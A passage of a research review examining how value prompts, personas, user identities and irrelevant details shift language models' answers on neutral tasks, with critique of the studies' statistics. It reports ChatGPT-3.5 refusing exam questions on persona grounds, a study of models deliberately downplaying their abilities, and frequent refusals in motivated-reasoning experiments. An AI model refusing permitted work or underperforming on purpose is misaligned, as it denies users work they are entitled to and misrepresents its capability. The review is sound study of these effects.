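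| Hours with the best grades | Reported average, one peak | Sample, one peak | Reported average, two peaks | Sample, two peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 44.94 | 46.72 | 44.97 | 47.43 |
| Short | 44.99 | 36.50 | 45.03 | 41.26 |
| Near the mean | 45.01 | 44.95 | 44.94 | 44.95 |

GPT-4 could evidently work out the average, since it reported about 45 hours every time, but its samples moved towards the hours with good grades. The opposed-pair contrast is 10.2 hours with a single peak, or about two thirds of a standard deviation, and 6.2 hours with two peaks. Most of the single-peak contrast comes from the version that favours short hours, which lowered the sample by 8.5 hours. The version that favours long hours raised it by only 1.8. The wording may explain the imbalance, because a warning about serious health risks is stronger than a recommendation.

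The effect persisted when the researchers used other invented words or replaced the doctors' advice with claims about fitness, mental health, social skills, creativity or sleep. With these claims, the samples averaged between 46.4 and 47.9 when long hours were good and between 38.2 and 43.3 when short hours were good. The researchers also moved the best grade to eight different points on the scale, and the samples shifted with it. GPT-4 still gave 46.98 when long hours were good and it was told not to pick unusually high numbers, and 40.35 when short hours were good and it was told not to pick unusually low ones. The researchers found statistically significant shifts in most of the other models they tested, including Claude 3 Opus.

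Two controls help test whether the shift is a prompt artefact. Samples didn't differ significantly from the listed numbers when the researchers left out the grades (p = 0.51) or assigned them at random (p = 0.52). Random grades work much like a placebo prompt, because they add the same kind of text without indicating which hours are good. The random-grade result shows that the presence of grades alone doesn't shift the samples.

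These results don't show that the model responds to goodness. Perhaps it gives extra weight to any number with a conspicuous label, such as A+. Random grades would hide this effect, because the labelled numbers would be spread evenly around the mean. A stricter placebo would replace the grades with ordered labels that don't imply approval, such as shelf numbers. The main experiment also changed the grades and the medical advice together, so it can't separate their effects, although the series with the moving best grade suggests that the grades matter.

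If the effect is real, it suggests that GPT-4 has a general tendency to let information about what is good influence its answers about what is true. A model with this tendency might shift on a neutral task whenever the prompt praises one option, even in passing. The effect differs from a default lean because the experiment's prompt supplies the ideal, so the results can't show which things GPT-4 favours by default. It also differs from the effect of a value prompt because the experiment's prompt attaches the value to the options without telling the model to hold it.

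### What people mean by "normal"

The drift might come from the meaning of words. Sivaprasad and colleagues cite the psychologists Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe, who found that people's idea of what is normal combines the average with the ideal. Someone who asks what a normal amount of television is may want to know what is reasonable as well as what is common. A model trained on human writing would learn this usage, and its answer would be a fair reading of the question, not a sign of bias. When 1,200 people did a version of the made-up-hobby experiment, the first number that came to mind also moved towards the good grades.

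This objection applies most strongly to the last of the study's three experiments. GPT-4 rated six short descriptions for each of eight concepts, such as a dog, a hospital or a high-school teacher, on how average and how ideal each was, and on how "good", "paradigmatic" and "prototypical" an example it was. In 39 of 46 cases, the combined score for the last three words fell on the ideal side of the average score. But "good example" contains a word of praise, so the question itself favours the ideal to some extent. Also, if the combined score were a blend of average and ideal, it should fall between the two, but for six of the eight concepts it was higher than both. GPT-4 may simply have given higher marks on those three questions.

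Word meaning explains less of the drift in the glubbing experiment. The researchers asked for the number in ten ways, some fairly technical. When they told GPT-4 to make sure the sample followed the distribution, its answers still averaged 47.8 hours when long hours were favoured and 42.9 when short hours were favoured. This gap of about 5 hours is half as large as in the main experiment. Two nearly identical requests for a "representative" number, a word that could easily suggest an ideal, produced gaps of 3.9 and 7.3 hours. If the drift came only from such words, the gaps should follow the wording more consistently.

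A better test would keep the numbers and grades fixed and change only what counts as a correct answer. One prompt would ask for a normal number of hours. The other would ask the model to predict the hours of the next person on the list, with instructions that only the prediction's accuracy will be scored. If the drift comes from the word "normal", it should disappear in the second prompt. If it persists, the ideal has distorted a factual prediction. Asking for the average wouldn't separate these two explanations, because a model can calculate an average from the list.

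This study tested GPT-4 and its contemporaries, which are now several generations old, so its results can't be assumed to hold for current systems. A later paper, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), used a different design. It tested 120 pairs of models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. Each pair consisted of a base model and an aligned model, a version with further training on what people approve of. The researchers correlated the probability that each model gave to each possible move with what people did. The base model's probabilities correlated more closely with people's choices in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

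Unlike the glubbing experiment, this comparison has a factual standard, because people had already made their choices. In two of the games, the researchers also asked the models to predict what a human would do, and base models predicted better than aligned ones in 105 of 108 comparisons. A misunderstanding of the word "normal" can't easily explain that result. But a worse prediction isn't necessarily a more idealistic one. Aligned models did better in one-shot games, where their predictions were closer to the choices that game theory recommends. Shapira and colleagues infer from the whole pattern that alignment shifts predictions towards how people should act. Here, "should" often means strategic rationality, which is a different ideal from drinking less or telling fewer lies.

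### Thirty everyday tasks

Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, gave models thirty ordinary tasks, from editing an email to writing short programs, without mentioning any values. They guessed in advance which value each task might bring out, such as environmentalism, privacy or community. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, completed every task 100 times in 2024, and 100 crowdworkers in the United States each completed every task once.

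| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a fruit basket at a farmers' market for $50 or at a chain store for $45 | 76% chose the market | Claude always did, the other five at most 5% of the time |
| Choose one of four flights, where the one with the lowest emissions costs more | 28% chose the lowest emissions | From 0% (Llama 2, Gemini) to about 50% (Llama 3, Claude) |
| Buy batteries for $15.00, or for $12.50 from a shop that sells customer data | 70% chose the dearer, private shop | All six always did |
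| Work out a restaurant bill including the tip | Average tip of 19.1% | From 9.0% (GPT-3.5) to 18.9% (Gemini) |
| Split ten students into two study groups | Average scores of the groups 6.2 points apart | 4.6 points for GPT-4o, 17.2 to 28.0 for the others |
| Choose transport from New York to Boston | 60% chose the train | All six always did |

On 21 of the 30 tasks, all six models differed significantly from the crowdworkers, and Claude differed on every task. The models also differed from one another on 27 tasks, so they don't all lean the same way. Each company's training seems to produce its own leanings, and even Llama 2 and Llama 3, both from Meta, often differed.

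A significant difference from people is weak evidence of bias, though, because a model's hundred answers are repeated draws from one system, while the human answers come from a hundred crowdworkers with different tastes. A model that always gives the most popular human answer will therefore differ significantly from people. For the train journey, all six models chose what most people chose, yet the study counts all six as different. There is also no single human answer for a model to deviate from, since the people agreed only slightly among themselves, scoring 0.14 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

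Some of the choices also depend on the order of the options in the prompt. Arunasalam and colleagues reworded the prompts for two tasks, and most results stayed the same. When they reordered the options in two tasks, all six models made substantially different choices, although no order brought them close to the human pattern. The original prompts for the basket, the flight and the batteries all put the option associated with a value first, so a model that tends to pick the first option would appear to value the environment and privacy. Order can't fully explain the results, since five models preferred the second option for the basket, but it may partly explain the 50% figure for flights. Nineteen of the thirty tasks had no ordered options, so this problem doesn't affect them.

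### Tasks that only seem neutral

The request for a restaurant total is not a fixed-answer task, because the prompt gives the subtotal and the tax but no tip rate. The model has to choose a rate, which determines how generous the user will be. The flight request leaves a similar gap, since the user doesn't say whether price or emissions matter more. Neither task meets the definition of value-neutral, because one can't say what a successful answer is without deciding whose preferences count.

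A task can also be value-neutral in one part and depend on values in another. One task was to cut $200 from a monthly budget. The total is a matter of arithmetic, and only three of the six models got it right. The choice between cutting restaurant meals and cutting church donations depends on what the user cares about. No model suggested cutting the rent, although some people did.

Such choices can be even harder to notice in code. Arunasalam and colleagues asked models for a function that checks whether names are valid, then tested the results on ten varied names, some with accents or three parts. GPT-4o's functions accepted 4.6 of them on average and Llama 2's accepted 6.9. The request never defines a valid name, so the model's assumption determines which people a form will reject, even though a programmer might see the task as purely technical. In another task, the models wrote a function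 to decide who gets an emergency payment, given each person's age and profession. Claude's code considered age 95% of the time and GPT-4o's 25%.

These tasks therefore show how a model fills gaps in a request, not whether it has a lean on value-neutral work. They also don't show why the model made a choice. Claude may have picked the farmers' market to support local business, or because a basket from a market seemed a nicer gift. The same tasks could test neutral work if the request specified what the user wanted. A request for the cheapest of the four flights has one right answer, and a model that still recommended the greenest one would have a lean strong enough to override its instructions.

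Open-design tasks such as the fish problem also leave gaps, which a model can fill with its defaults, as it does when choosing a flight. Unlike the flight choice, the result can then be checked with a neutral score that doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

### What Claude expresses in real conversations

A default measured on one task may not hold on another. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, examined this in a random sample of 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in February 2025. The researchers kept the 308,210 conversations in which the reply required interpretation beyond reporting facts. A Claude model then listed the values in each, defined as any consideration about what is good or desirable that seemed to guide the reply. Human reviewers judged these labels accurate 98.8% of the time.

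The list contained 3,307 values. The most frequent were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). These come closest to a default profile for Claude, and they mostly describe how to do a job well. They are hard to interpret as leanings, since any competent assistant will give a thorough reply to a user who asks for a detailed report.

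Most of the other values were rare and depended on the task. Claude tended to emphasise healthy boundaries when giving relationship advice and historical accuracy when discussing controversial events. Its values also varied with those the user expressed. Claude often responded to authenticity with authenticity, and often responded with honesty when users favoured deception. It strongly resisted the user's values in only 3.0% of conversations.

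A user's stated value resembles a value prompt, so this mirroring suggests that such statements influence replies outside the laboratory. But Huang, Durmus and colleagues describe associations and did not assign users' values at random. People who talk about authenticity probably also ask for different things, such as help with a personal essay, and the request alone might bring out the same value in the reply. Separating the user's values from the task would take an experiment that pairs the same request with different stated values. The researchers' filter also removed the 56% of conversations that relied mainly on facts, which would include most fixed-answer tasks.

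## Social and political identities on exam questions

Exam questions, unlike requests in real conversations, stay the same whatever values or identity a prompt assigns. The claim that an assigned identity can expose hidden bias on such neutral tasks goes back to *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023). The researchers told models to answer exam questions as different people, such as a religious person or a Barack Obama supporter. Many of these personas scored badly, and the researchers concluded that the models have deep-rooted bias beneath "a veneer of fairness".

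### Nineteen personas and three instructions

The personas cover five groups:

- **Disability:** physically disabled, able-bodied
- **Religion:** Jewish, Christian, atheist, religious
- **Race:** African, Hispanic, Asian, Caucasian
- **Gender:** man, woman, transgender man, transgender woman, non-binary
- **Politics:** lifelong Democrat, lifelong Republican, Obama supporter, Donald Trump supporter

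The 24 datasets contain about 4,200 questions. Twenty-two are subjects from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, one tests reasoning about sports, and one, MBPP, asks for short Python programs that must pass given tests. All are value-neutral except an MMLU subject on moral scenarios.

Gupta and colleagues introduced each persona with three instructions, which they chose from ten candidates. In the first, they told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona"; in the second, to answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity"; and in the third, that it was critical to stay true to the role's characteristics. They discarded any candidate under which the model failed to correctly report a test persona's age, religion, hair colour and other attributes, so the instructions they kept were ones that reliably made the model adopt a persona.

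Answers varied a little between runs even at temperature zero, so the researchers ran every combination three times, and each score is an average of nine runs. For comparison, they ran the questions with no persona and with the personas "Human" and "Average Human". "Human" works as a placebo because it combines the same demanding instruction with a label that fits everyone. Its scores did not differ significantly from those with no persona.

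Only the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 was tested with this full design. GPT-4-Turbo, Llama-2-70b-chat and the November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 were each tested with 12 personas, one instruction and one run.

### How far the scores fell

With ChatGPT-3.5, 80% of the personas scored significantly below "Human" on at least one dataset. This criterion is lenient because each persona has 24 chances to meet it, but some of the drops were far too large and widespread to be luck. The physically disabled persona scored 33% lower than the able-bodied one on average, and significantly lower on 23 of the 24 datasets. Score drops are relative, so a fall from 60 correct answers to 40 counts as 33%. The religious persona scored more than 35% below "Human" overall and 69% below it in college chemistry. The man, woman and Caucasian personas showed no significant overall drop.

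Gupta and colleagues report bias in 42% of personas for GPT-4-Turbo, meaning that 5 of 12 personas differed significantly from "Human" in overall accuracy: the physically disabled, atheist and religious personas, and the Obama and Trump supporters. The differences were small, and the disability gap was much narrower than in ChatGPT-3.5. The 80% figure for ChatGPT-3.5 counts something else, so comparing the two percentages doesn't show how much the newer model improved.

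The pattern of losses varied among the three models, all from a single year. Llama-2 had a smaller disability gap than ChatGPT-3.5 but larger gender gaps, with significant differences between two gender personas on 13 datasets. The November version of ChatGPT-3.5 had wider gaps than the June version.

### Open refusals and silent errors

ChatGPT-3.5 sometimes declined to answer and gave its assigned identity as the reason. When assigned the persona of a physically disabled person, it wrote that it was "unable to perform mathematical calculations". As a Trump supporter, it wrote that it focused on supporting the president's policies and so knew little about transition metals. Gupta and colleagues call these replies abstentions and count them as errors. Abstentions made up 58% of the errors for the physically disabled persona, 49% for the religious one and 35% for the atheist one, but under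 11% for the personas based on race, gender or politics.

Abstentions are visible in the model's reply, but developers can more easily miss silent errors, where the model works through the problem and gives a wrong answer without mentioning the persona. To isolate these errors, the researchers compared pairs of personas only on questions that the model had tried to answer under both. The disability gap shrank, but large differences remained. In college mathematics, the Trump supporter still scored 39% below the Obama supporter, though the exact size of that gap is unreliable because it comes from a single run on at most 99 questions.

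An abstention shows that the model assumes something about the persona, but not whether the model could have solved the problem. Scores alone can't show whether a silent error means that the persona disrupted the model's reasoning or that the model played a weaker student convincingly.

### Religious and political personas

The religious and political personas are the most similar to value profiles because they imply values without stating them. The table lists the three subjects with the largest gaps for each pair in ChatGPT-3.5. These are the largest gaps among 24 datasets, so typical gaps were smaller.

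| Higher-scoring persona | Lower-scoring persona | Largest relative gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Atheist | Religious | College physics 56%, high-school chemistry 56%, machine learning 53% |
| Jewish | Christian | College mathematics 26%, machine learning 24%, college physics 23% |
| Obama supporter | Trump supporter | Python programs 49%, moral scenarios 27%, college physics 27% |
| Lifelong Democrat | Lifelong Republican | Professional law 17%, Python programs 14%, sociology 10% |

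The religious persona scored far below the atheist persona in natural science but matched it in mathematics. If the persona text had only distracted the model, scores would probably have dropped in both subjects. A drop in science but not mathematics fits the common idea that religion and science conflict.

Yet the atheist persona also scored significantly below "Human" on at least 83% of the datasets. If the model simply linked religion with poor science and atheism with good science, the atheist persona should have done at least as well as the baseline. Some abstentions suggest that the model treated religion as relevant to every question, whether or not the persona was religious. Asked about the absolute poverty line, for example, the atheist persona declined to answer because it did not believe that a higher power had set one.

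The political results also cast doubt on values as the explanation. A lifelong Republican and a Trump supporter presumably share many political values, but on Python programs the gap was 14% between lifelong Democrats and lifelong Republicans and 49% between the two presidents' supporters. The popular image of each president's supporters would explain this better than a difference in values, although the labels may differ in both.

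### Instructions to avoid the bias

Gupta and colleagues then tried to remove the gaps by adding a sentence to the persona instruction. They tested two wordings of most of these sentences, on four subjects for each pair of personas. Averaging their results over the four subjects gives these relative gaps:

| Added to the instruction | Able-bodied against disabled | Atheist against religious |
|---|---|---|
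| Nothing | 44% | 53% |
| Do not refuse to answer | 48% and 26% | 51% and 46% |
| Avoid stereotypes about the role | 35% and 33% | 40% and 44% |
| Treat the role as no less able than any human | 25% and 25% | 54% and 59% |
| Make the persona a specialist in the subject | 6% | 1% |

The researchers judged the general instructions ineffective. That is fair for the religious persona, but for the disabled persona, the request to assume ordinary human ability nearly halved the gap, though a large gap remained. The prompt also kept the original instruction that staying true to the role was critical, which worked against all of these general instructions.

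Only the last change came close to closing both gaps. It replaced "a physically disabled person" with a physically disabled historian for history questions and a physically disabled lawyer for legal ones. Describing the persona more vaguely as an expert in the subject left gaps of 50% and 20%. Gupta and colleagues considered the specialist version impractical because users often switch between topics that no single job title covers.

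### Knowing a stereotype and holding a bias

A person can know the stereotype that religious people are bad at physics without believing it. The same distinction applies to a language model's behaviour. A model that has learned a stereotype can reproduce it when a prompt calls for it, for example by playing a character. The model is biased if the stereotype affects how it treats people even when the prompt doesn't call for it, for example when it grades their answers or gives them advice.

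If ChatGPT-3.5 were biased against a group, its accuracy when playing a member of that group should still drop when the persona instruction is changed, and it should also underrate members of the group outside role-play. If it had only learned that the stereotype exists, its accuracy should drop only in role-play, in line with common beliefs about who is good at what. The drops should also disappear when the prompt supplies facts that contradict the stereotype.

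Models may also do worse because they are following instructions. Telling a model to mirror a persona's knowledge and abilities amounts to asking for worse answers whenever the persona would know less. If so, the size of the drop should depend on how insistently the prompt demands imitation, and characters with no social stigma should also cause losses. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* treats a persona as a simulated character, which need not be human. As its title indicates, models can underperform to fit the character.

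Several of Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that the model was obeying the prompt rather than revealing an inherent bias. The physically disabled persona's average drop was 53% under the most damaging of the three instructions, compared with 40% across all three. The disabled historian persona did almost as well as the able-bodied one, though its score should also have dropped if the model associated disability with impaired reasoning. A persona that was both physically disabled and religious scored higher than either identity alone, which should not have happened if each label stood for a fixed loss of ability.

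A persona can lower accuracy even when its stereotype is flattering. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), every version of an expert persona lowered accuracy on MMLU, though short versions lowered it less. These drops are poor evidence of bias against experts. Irrelevant personas can also change accuracy, so part of any drop may be unrelated to the group in the prompt.

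But obedience can't explain which personas lose marks. Accurately imitating a physically disabled person would not lower scores in world history, yet this persona scored 64% below "Human" there. Most men and women couldn't answer college chemistry questions, yet ChatGPT-3.5 did not lower its scores when told to mirror a man or a woman. The model must have learned in training to limit itself for some labels and not others.

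The two explanations work best together. A learned association determines which personas the model plays as less able, and the instruction to imitate a persona turns that association into wrong answers. The results can be explained without assuming that ChatGPT-3.5 itself has a low opinion of these groups. When asked directly, it denies that disability affects mathematical ability. Gupta and colleagues interpret these denials as a veneer over a deeper bias, but a model that had learned the stereotype without believing it would give the same denials. The results also don't reveal a default lean, since the model's scores drop only when the prompt names a group.

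Naming a single attribute may itself encourage stereotyping, because it suggests that the attribute should affect the answer. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared ways of conveying gender and ethnicity to five open models. The models' self-descriptions were less stereotyped when the prompt used a name, such as Ms. Garcia, or a short interview instead of a direct label. The tasks were self-descriptions and opinion surveys, so the results don't show whether a name would also have raised the exam scores.

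### Exams without a demand for imitation

If the losses come partly from models obeying an instruction to imitate a persona, they should shrink when that instruction is removed. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) used only a short sentence such as "You are a migrant" and told the model to reply with just the letter of the answer. They tested four models on 18 MMLU subjects and compared personas within each of three groups, which were sex, ethnicity and type of migrant. Of 720 comparisons, 5 were significant at the usual 5% threshold, where chance alone could have produced as many as 36. After a correction for the number of tests, 2 remained significant.

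The result fits the obedience account, but the experiment differs from Gupta and colleagues' in other ways. It used later models, and its letter-only format made it hard for them to abstain or reason in character. It also had no disabled, religious or political personas, which had shown the largest losses in 2023.

Sorokovikova and colleagues then gave the identity to the user instead of the model, which comes closer to testing whether a model holds a bias. When the models judged whether a user's answer was correct, they accepted women's answers, including wrong ones, more often than men's in every comparison with a significant difference. When users asked what salary to request, 111 of 400 comparisons between personas were significant, and women often received substantially lower figures than men. A general bias against women can't explain both results. The salary question also has no fixed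 answer, and the models may have been repeating real differences in pay. Even so, they gave different advice to people applying for the same job, without being told to adopt a persona.

On questions with a correct answer, a user's identity has a smaller effect. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a sentence such as "I am Asian" or "I am unemployed" to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Across 18 identities, the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B varied by up to 3.8%. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell true answers from false ones. The best probes were right 86–87% of the time regardless of the stated identity. The information needed to answer was still present, so the identity affected the model's output rather than its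 knowledge. Silent errors under a persona may arise in the same way, though Zhang and colleagues did not test personas.

Instructions to ignore identity also had mixed effects in this study. With gpt-oss-20B, they cut the average deviation between identities from 4.5 points to 0.6 on a hard general-knowledge exam, but increased it on a test of refusing harmful requests. The exam result suggests that a corrective sentence is more likely to work when nothing else in the prompt tells the model to imitate someone.

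A model can also carry information about a group without using it. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing the entire demographic identity in the prompt shifted a small Mistral model's predicted opinions by only 3.9% of the model's total error.

### Newer models

The figures from 2023 do not describe current models, because ChatGPT-3.5 is many generations old and Gupta and colleagues' comparison showed how much the effect depends on the model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, give a more general reason for caution. They measured how training changed the effects of 57 persona attributes in seven families of small open models, then used the pattern from one family to predict another. In 40 of 42 cases, these predictions were less accurate than assuming that training strengthens or weakens every effect equally.

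Later results are mixed. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) includes religious and political personas similar to those from 2023 and finds only minor differences in stability between identity categories on multiple-choice questions, mostly in smaller models. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) reports larger effects on multi-step tasks. GPT-4o-mini scored up to 19% lower under racial personas, and DeepSeek-V3 showed similarly large changes. These are the most extreme results among many combinations of persona and task, but they show that the problem also occurs in models newer than ChatGPT-3.5.

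Recent assistants also store facts about their users. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested whether these stored facts lead a model to leave out information that a user needs for a decision. The researchers expected Gemini and DeepSeek to omit such information at least 10 percentage points more often for some groups, such as users with dyslexia or little schooling. The largest increase was 8 points, for Gemini with users who spoke English as a second language, and most effects were indistinguishable from zero. Users' stored preferences had more influence than their stored identities.

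### Trust between agents

A persona can also affect a neutral task through the way other models respond to it. In November 2025, Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, had pairs of AI agents discuss questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. They gave one agent a gender or race with Gupta and colleagues' first instruction, the one about knowledge and abilities, and left the other without a persona. One agent started with a correct answer and the other with a wrong one. The researchers had written both answers in advance with the help of models, so changing the persona changed only the label. They measured trust as follows:

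trust in a persona = cases where the other agent adopts the persona's answer / all cases

They also measured trust in debates over social and political claims and tested each persona's accuracy on GPQA without discussion. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest personas in each group.

| Model and personas | Accuracy on GPQA | Trust on GPQA | Trust in debates |
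|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, gender | 5.0 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o, race | 3.3 | 5.0 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, gender | 2.2 | 10.8 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, race | 4.2 | 8.5 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, gender | 4.4 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, race | 5.7 | 2.4 | 9.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy is fairly stable across personas while trust is not. The contrast is clear for Gemini and for the debates about race, but on the science questions DeepSeek's trust gaps are smaller than its accuracy gaps. Accuracy was also less stable than these gaps suggest. DeepSeek's gender personas scored close to one another but differed from the no-persona baseline by 18 points on average. An opinion about one gender can't explain a shift that all the gender personas share. The wording of the instruction can't fully explain it either, because the race personas used the same wording and differed from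 the baseline by only 4.3 points.

The small accuracy gaps are consistent with the findings from 2023, when ChatGPT-3.5 also showed limited differences by race and gender. They show that telling a model to mirror a persona's abilities doesn't necessarily produce large gaps between groups.

The trust results are better evidence of an inherent bias, because the agent deciding whether to change its answer had no persona to imitate. Unexpectedly, agents tended to trust men and White people less. In the debates, GPT-4o yielded to a White persona 66% of the time and to an Asian one 79%. Li and colleagues compare this with public distrust of elites. Training against discrimination might also produce this pattern if it overcorrects, but the experiment can't test that.

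This kind of bias can change the answer to a question that has nothing to do with race. GPT-4o agents with Black and White personas discussed questions for five rounds. Their agreed answers were 10% more accurate when the Black persona started with the correct answer and the White persona with the wrong one than when the starting answers were swapped.

### Political identity and motivated reasoning

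In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) had three newer models label 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hateful while playing one of 21 personas. Political personas stood out again. With Mistral Medium, their labels had an agreement score of 0.57, where 1 means perfect agreement, while every other group scored at least 0.83. Labelling hate speech isn't a value-neutral task, so people with different politics might well disagree too. Personas had very small effects on the labels for commonsense questions and the sentiment of film reviews, which are closer to neutral.

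The hate-speech task also shows how a model's default tendency can make one persona look more capable. All three models rated posts as more severe than human annotators did, with or without a persona. With Mistral Medium and GPT-OSS-120B, the right-wing persona was more accurate than the left-wing one. The more accurate personas, including the right-wing one, tended to overrate severity less, so the right-wing persona may have scored well by offsetting the models' tendency rather than by improving their reasoning.

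Political identity could also affect reasoning by giving the model a conclusion to defend, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political experiments with ten models, mostly without personas. In one of the original experiments, people read about an energy law after learning that they would have to justify either their party affiliation or their opinion of the law. Those who expected to justify their affiliation moved towards their party's position.

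The models did not follow the human pattern. Across the four experiments, each model's average correlation with the human results was between −0.08 and 0.42, where 1 would mean the experimental conditions ranked in the same order. Giving some of the models demographic personas in one experiment didn't produce the human pattern either. Pate and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which personas did seem to induce motivated reasoning. The experiments concern policy opinions, so they bear only indirectly on exams, where a question about transition metals has no partisan answer. Still, they offer little support for the idea that a Trump-supporting persona fails at chemistry by reasoning towards its party's side.

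Refusals remained common. Only three of the ten models gave enough answers for analysis in all four experiments, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave too few in every one. The information or motivation in the prompt also affected how often a model opted out. If a researcher scored only the completed answers, a prompt could appear to change a model's opinion when it had mainly changed which questions the model answered.

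## Names and favourite colours as a test of irrelevant text

When a religious, political or expert persona changes a model's accuracy, the cause may be what the model associates with the label or just the presence of a persona. Adding an irrelevant detail instead can help separate these explanations. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models a name or a favourite colour before asking them questions with checkable answers, and accuracy often fell.

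### A preference with no bearing on the task

The sentence "Your favorite color is green" can serve as a placebo for a value prompt. Like a value prompt, it assigns the model a preference, but a preference for green is no reason to answer a chemistry question differently. If accuracy changes anyway, a similar change under a value prompt may have nothing to do with the value.

The researchers used six colours (red, blue, green, yellow, black and white) and twelve names, including Alexander, Fatima, Gustavo and Yumi. Names are weaker placebos than colours because they suggest a gender and a culture that a model may associate with ability. Both kinds of sentence are far shorter than the 132-word placebo in the coding experiment, so they don't test the effect of a long irrelevant passage.

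The models were three sizes each of Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The smallest had about 2 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest had 72 billion. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 fixed-answer questions on school and competition mathematics, academic subjects, common misconceptions and logic puzzles. The models ran at temperature zero, and a program searched their replies for the answer.

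### The worst colour and the worst name

Luz de Araujo and colleagues start from the principle that irrelevant details should not affect performance. They measure how far a model departs from it as follows:

robustness = lowest value, across the irrelevant personas, of (accuracy with the persona − accuracy with no persona)

They calculate this separately for colours and names, for each model and task. The ideal result is zero. A result of −5 means the most harmful colour or name lowered accuracy by five percentage points, while a positive result means even the worst one raised accuracy.

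Depending on the model and the attribute, the result differed significantly from zero on 14% to 59% of tasks. Most of these differences were drops, and the largest were 29.1 points for a colour and 29.7 for a name. Luz de Araujo (2025), in *Specification overfitting in NLP systems*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study, gives percentages for each model. They correspond to these numbers of tasks with a significant drop, out of 27:

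| Model | Worst of six colours | Worst of twelve names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 7 | 4 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 8 | 9 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 8 | 13 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 11 | 6 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 14 | 16 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 13 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 4 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 7 | 11 |

*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the finding as drops of up to 30 percentage points. That is the largest drop among 486 results, one for each combination of nine models, 27 tasks and two attributes, and each of these is itself the worst of six or twelve results.

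### How much of this is chance

The metric is flawed because the worst of several results tends to be negative even when no prompt has any effect. Suppose each measured difference is only random error, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The lowest of six such errors is about −1.27s on average, and the lowest of twelve is about −1.63s, so adding more harmless names would make a model look less robust.

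Such errors occur even at temperature zero. A change in the prompt can turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and on a limited set of questions these changes rarely cancel out. If a new sentence changes whether 50 of a task's 500 answers are correct, with either direction equally likely, the standard deviation of the net change is the square root of 50, or about 7 questions, which is 1.4 percentage points. The worst of six such sentences would then lower accuracy by about 1.8 points on average, and the worst of twelve by about 2.3, even though none of them makes the model less able.

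Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, describe the same problem in studies of whether a model is equally accurate for different social groups. Measures based on the best or worst group exaggerate the disparities because they ignore the random error in each group's score. Bootstrapping, a common way to estimate uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the data, doesn't solve the problem and adds error of its own. The variance between groups is easier to correct:

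expected variance of the measured scores = true variance between groups + average squared standard error

A researcher can estimate the last term and subtract it. When Lum and colleagues applied such a correction to a real income dataset, disparities that had looked statistically significant no longer were. A similar correction would estimate how much accuracy really varies among names and colours.

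Luz de Araujo and colleagues count a difference only if its p value is at most 0.05, which excludes most small negative results. But they report no adjustment for choosing the worst persona, and each extra persona adds another chance of a false positive. If the tests are two-sided, a persona with no real effect will show a significant drop 2.5% of the time. If the tests are also independent, the chance that at least one such persona does is 14% with six personas (1 − 0.975⁶) and 26% with twelve.

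Chance could therefore produce significant drops on about 4 of the 27 tasks for colours and 7 for names. Several entries in the table are no higher than that, including the 4 tasks for Qwen2.5 3B with colours and the 6 for Llama 3 3B with names. Across all nine models, colours produced 81 significant drops and names produced 91, compared with about 34 and 64 expected by chance. The real excess is probably somewhat larger, because all the personas for a task share one baseline, so their errors are correlated and there are fewer independent chances for a false positive.

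Other results are harder to attribute to chance. A drop of nearly 30 points is far too large to be random variation, even on the smallest task, which has 200 questions. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, the worst name significantly lowered accuracy in all nine models, by 3.5 to 12.4 points.

The researchers also fitted a regression that averages over the names and colours instead of choosing the worst. Names and colours both still lowered accuracy significantly. The estimated loss from a favourite colour was larger than the loss from telling the model that it had a middle-school education. Someone who tested only the education persona might have concluded that the model was imitating a person with little schooling.

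Colours may not be completely free of meaning, though. Talk of favourite colours is common in writing for children, so the sentence might lead a model to play someone younger and less knowledgeable. The study does not test this. Placebos on several unrelated topics would help, since they are unlikely to share the same association.

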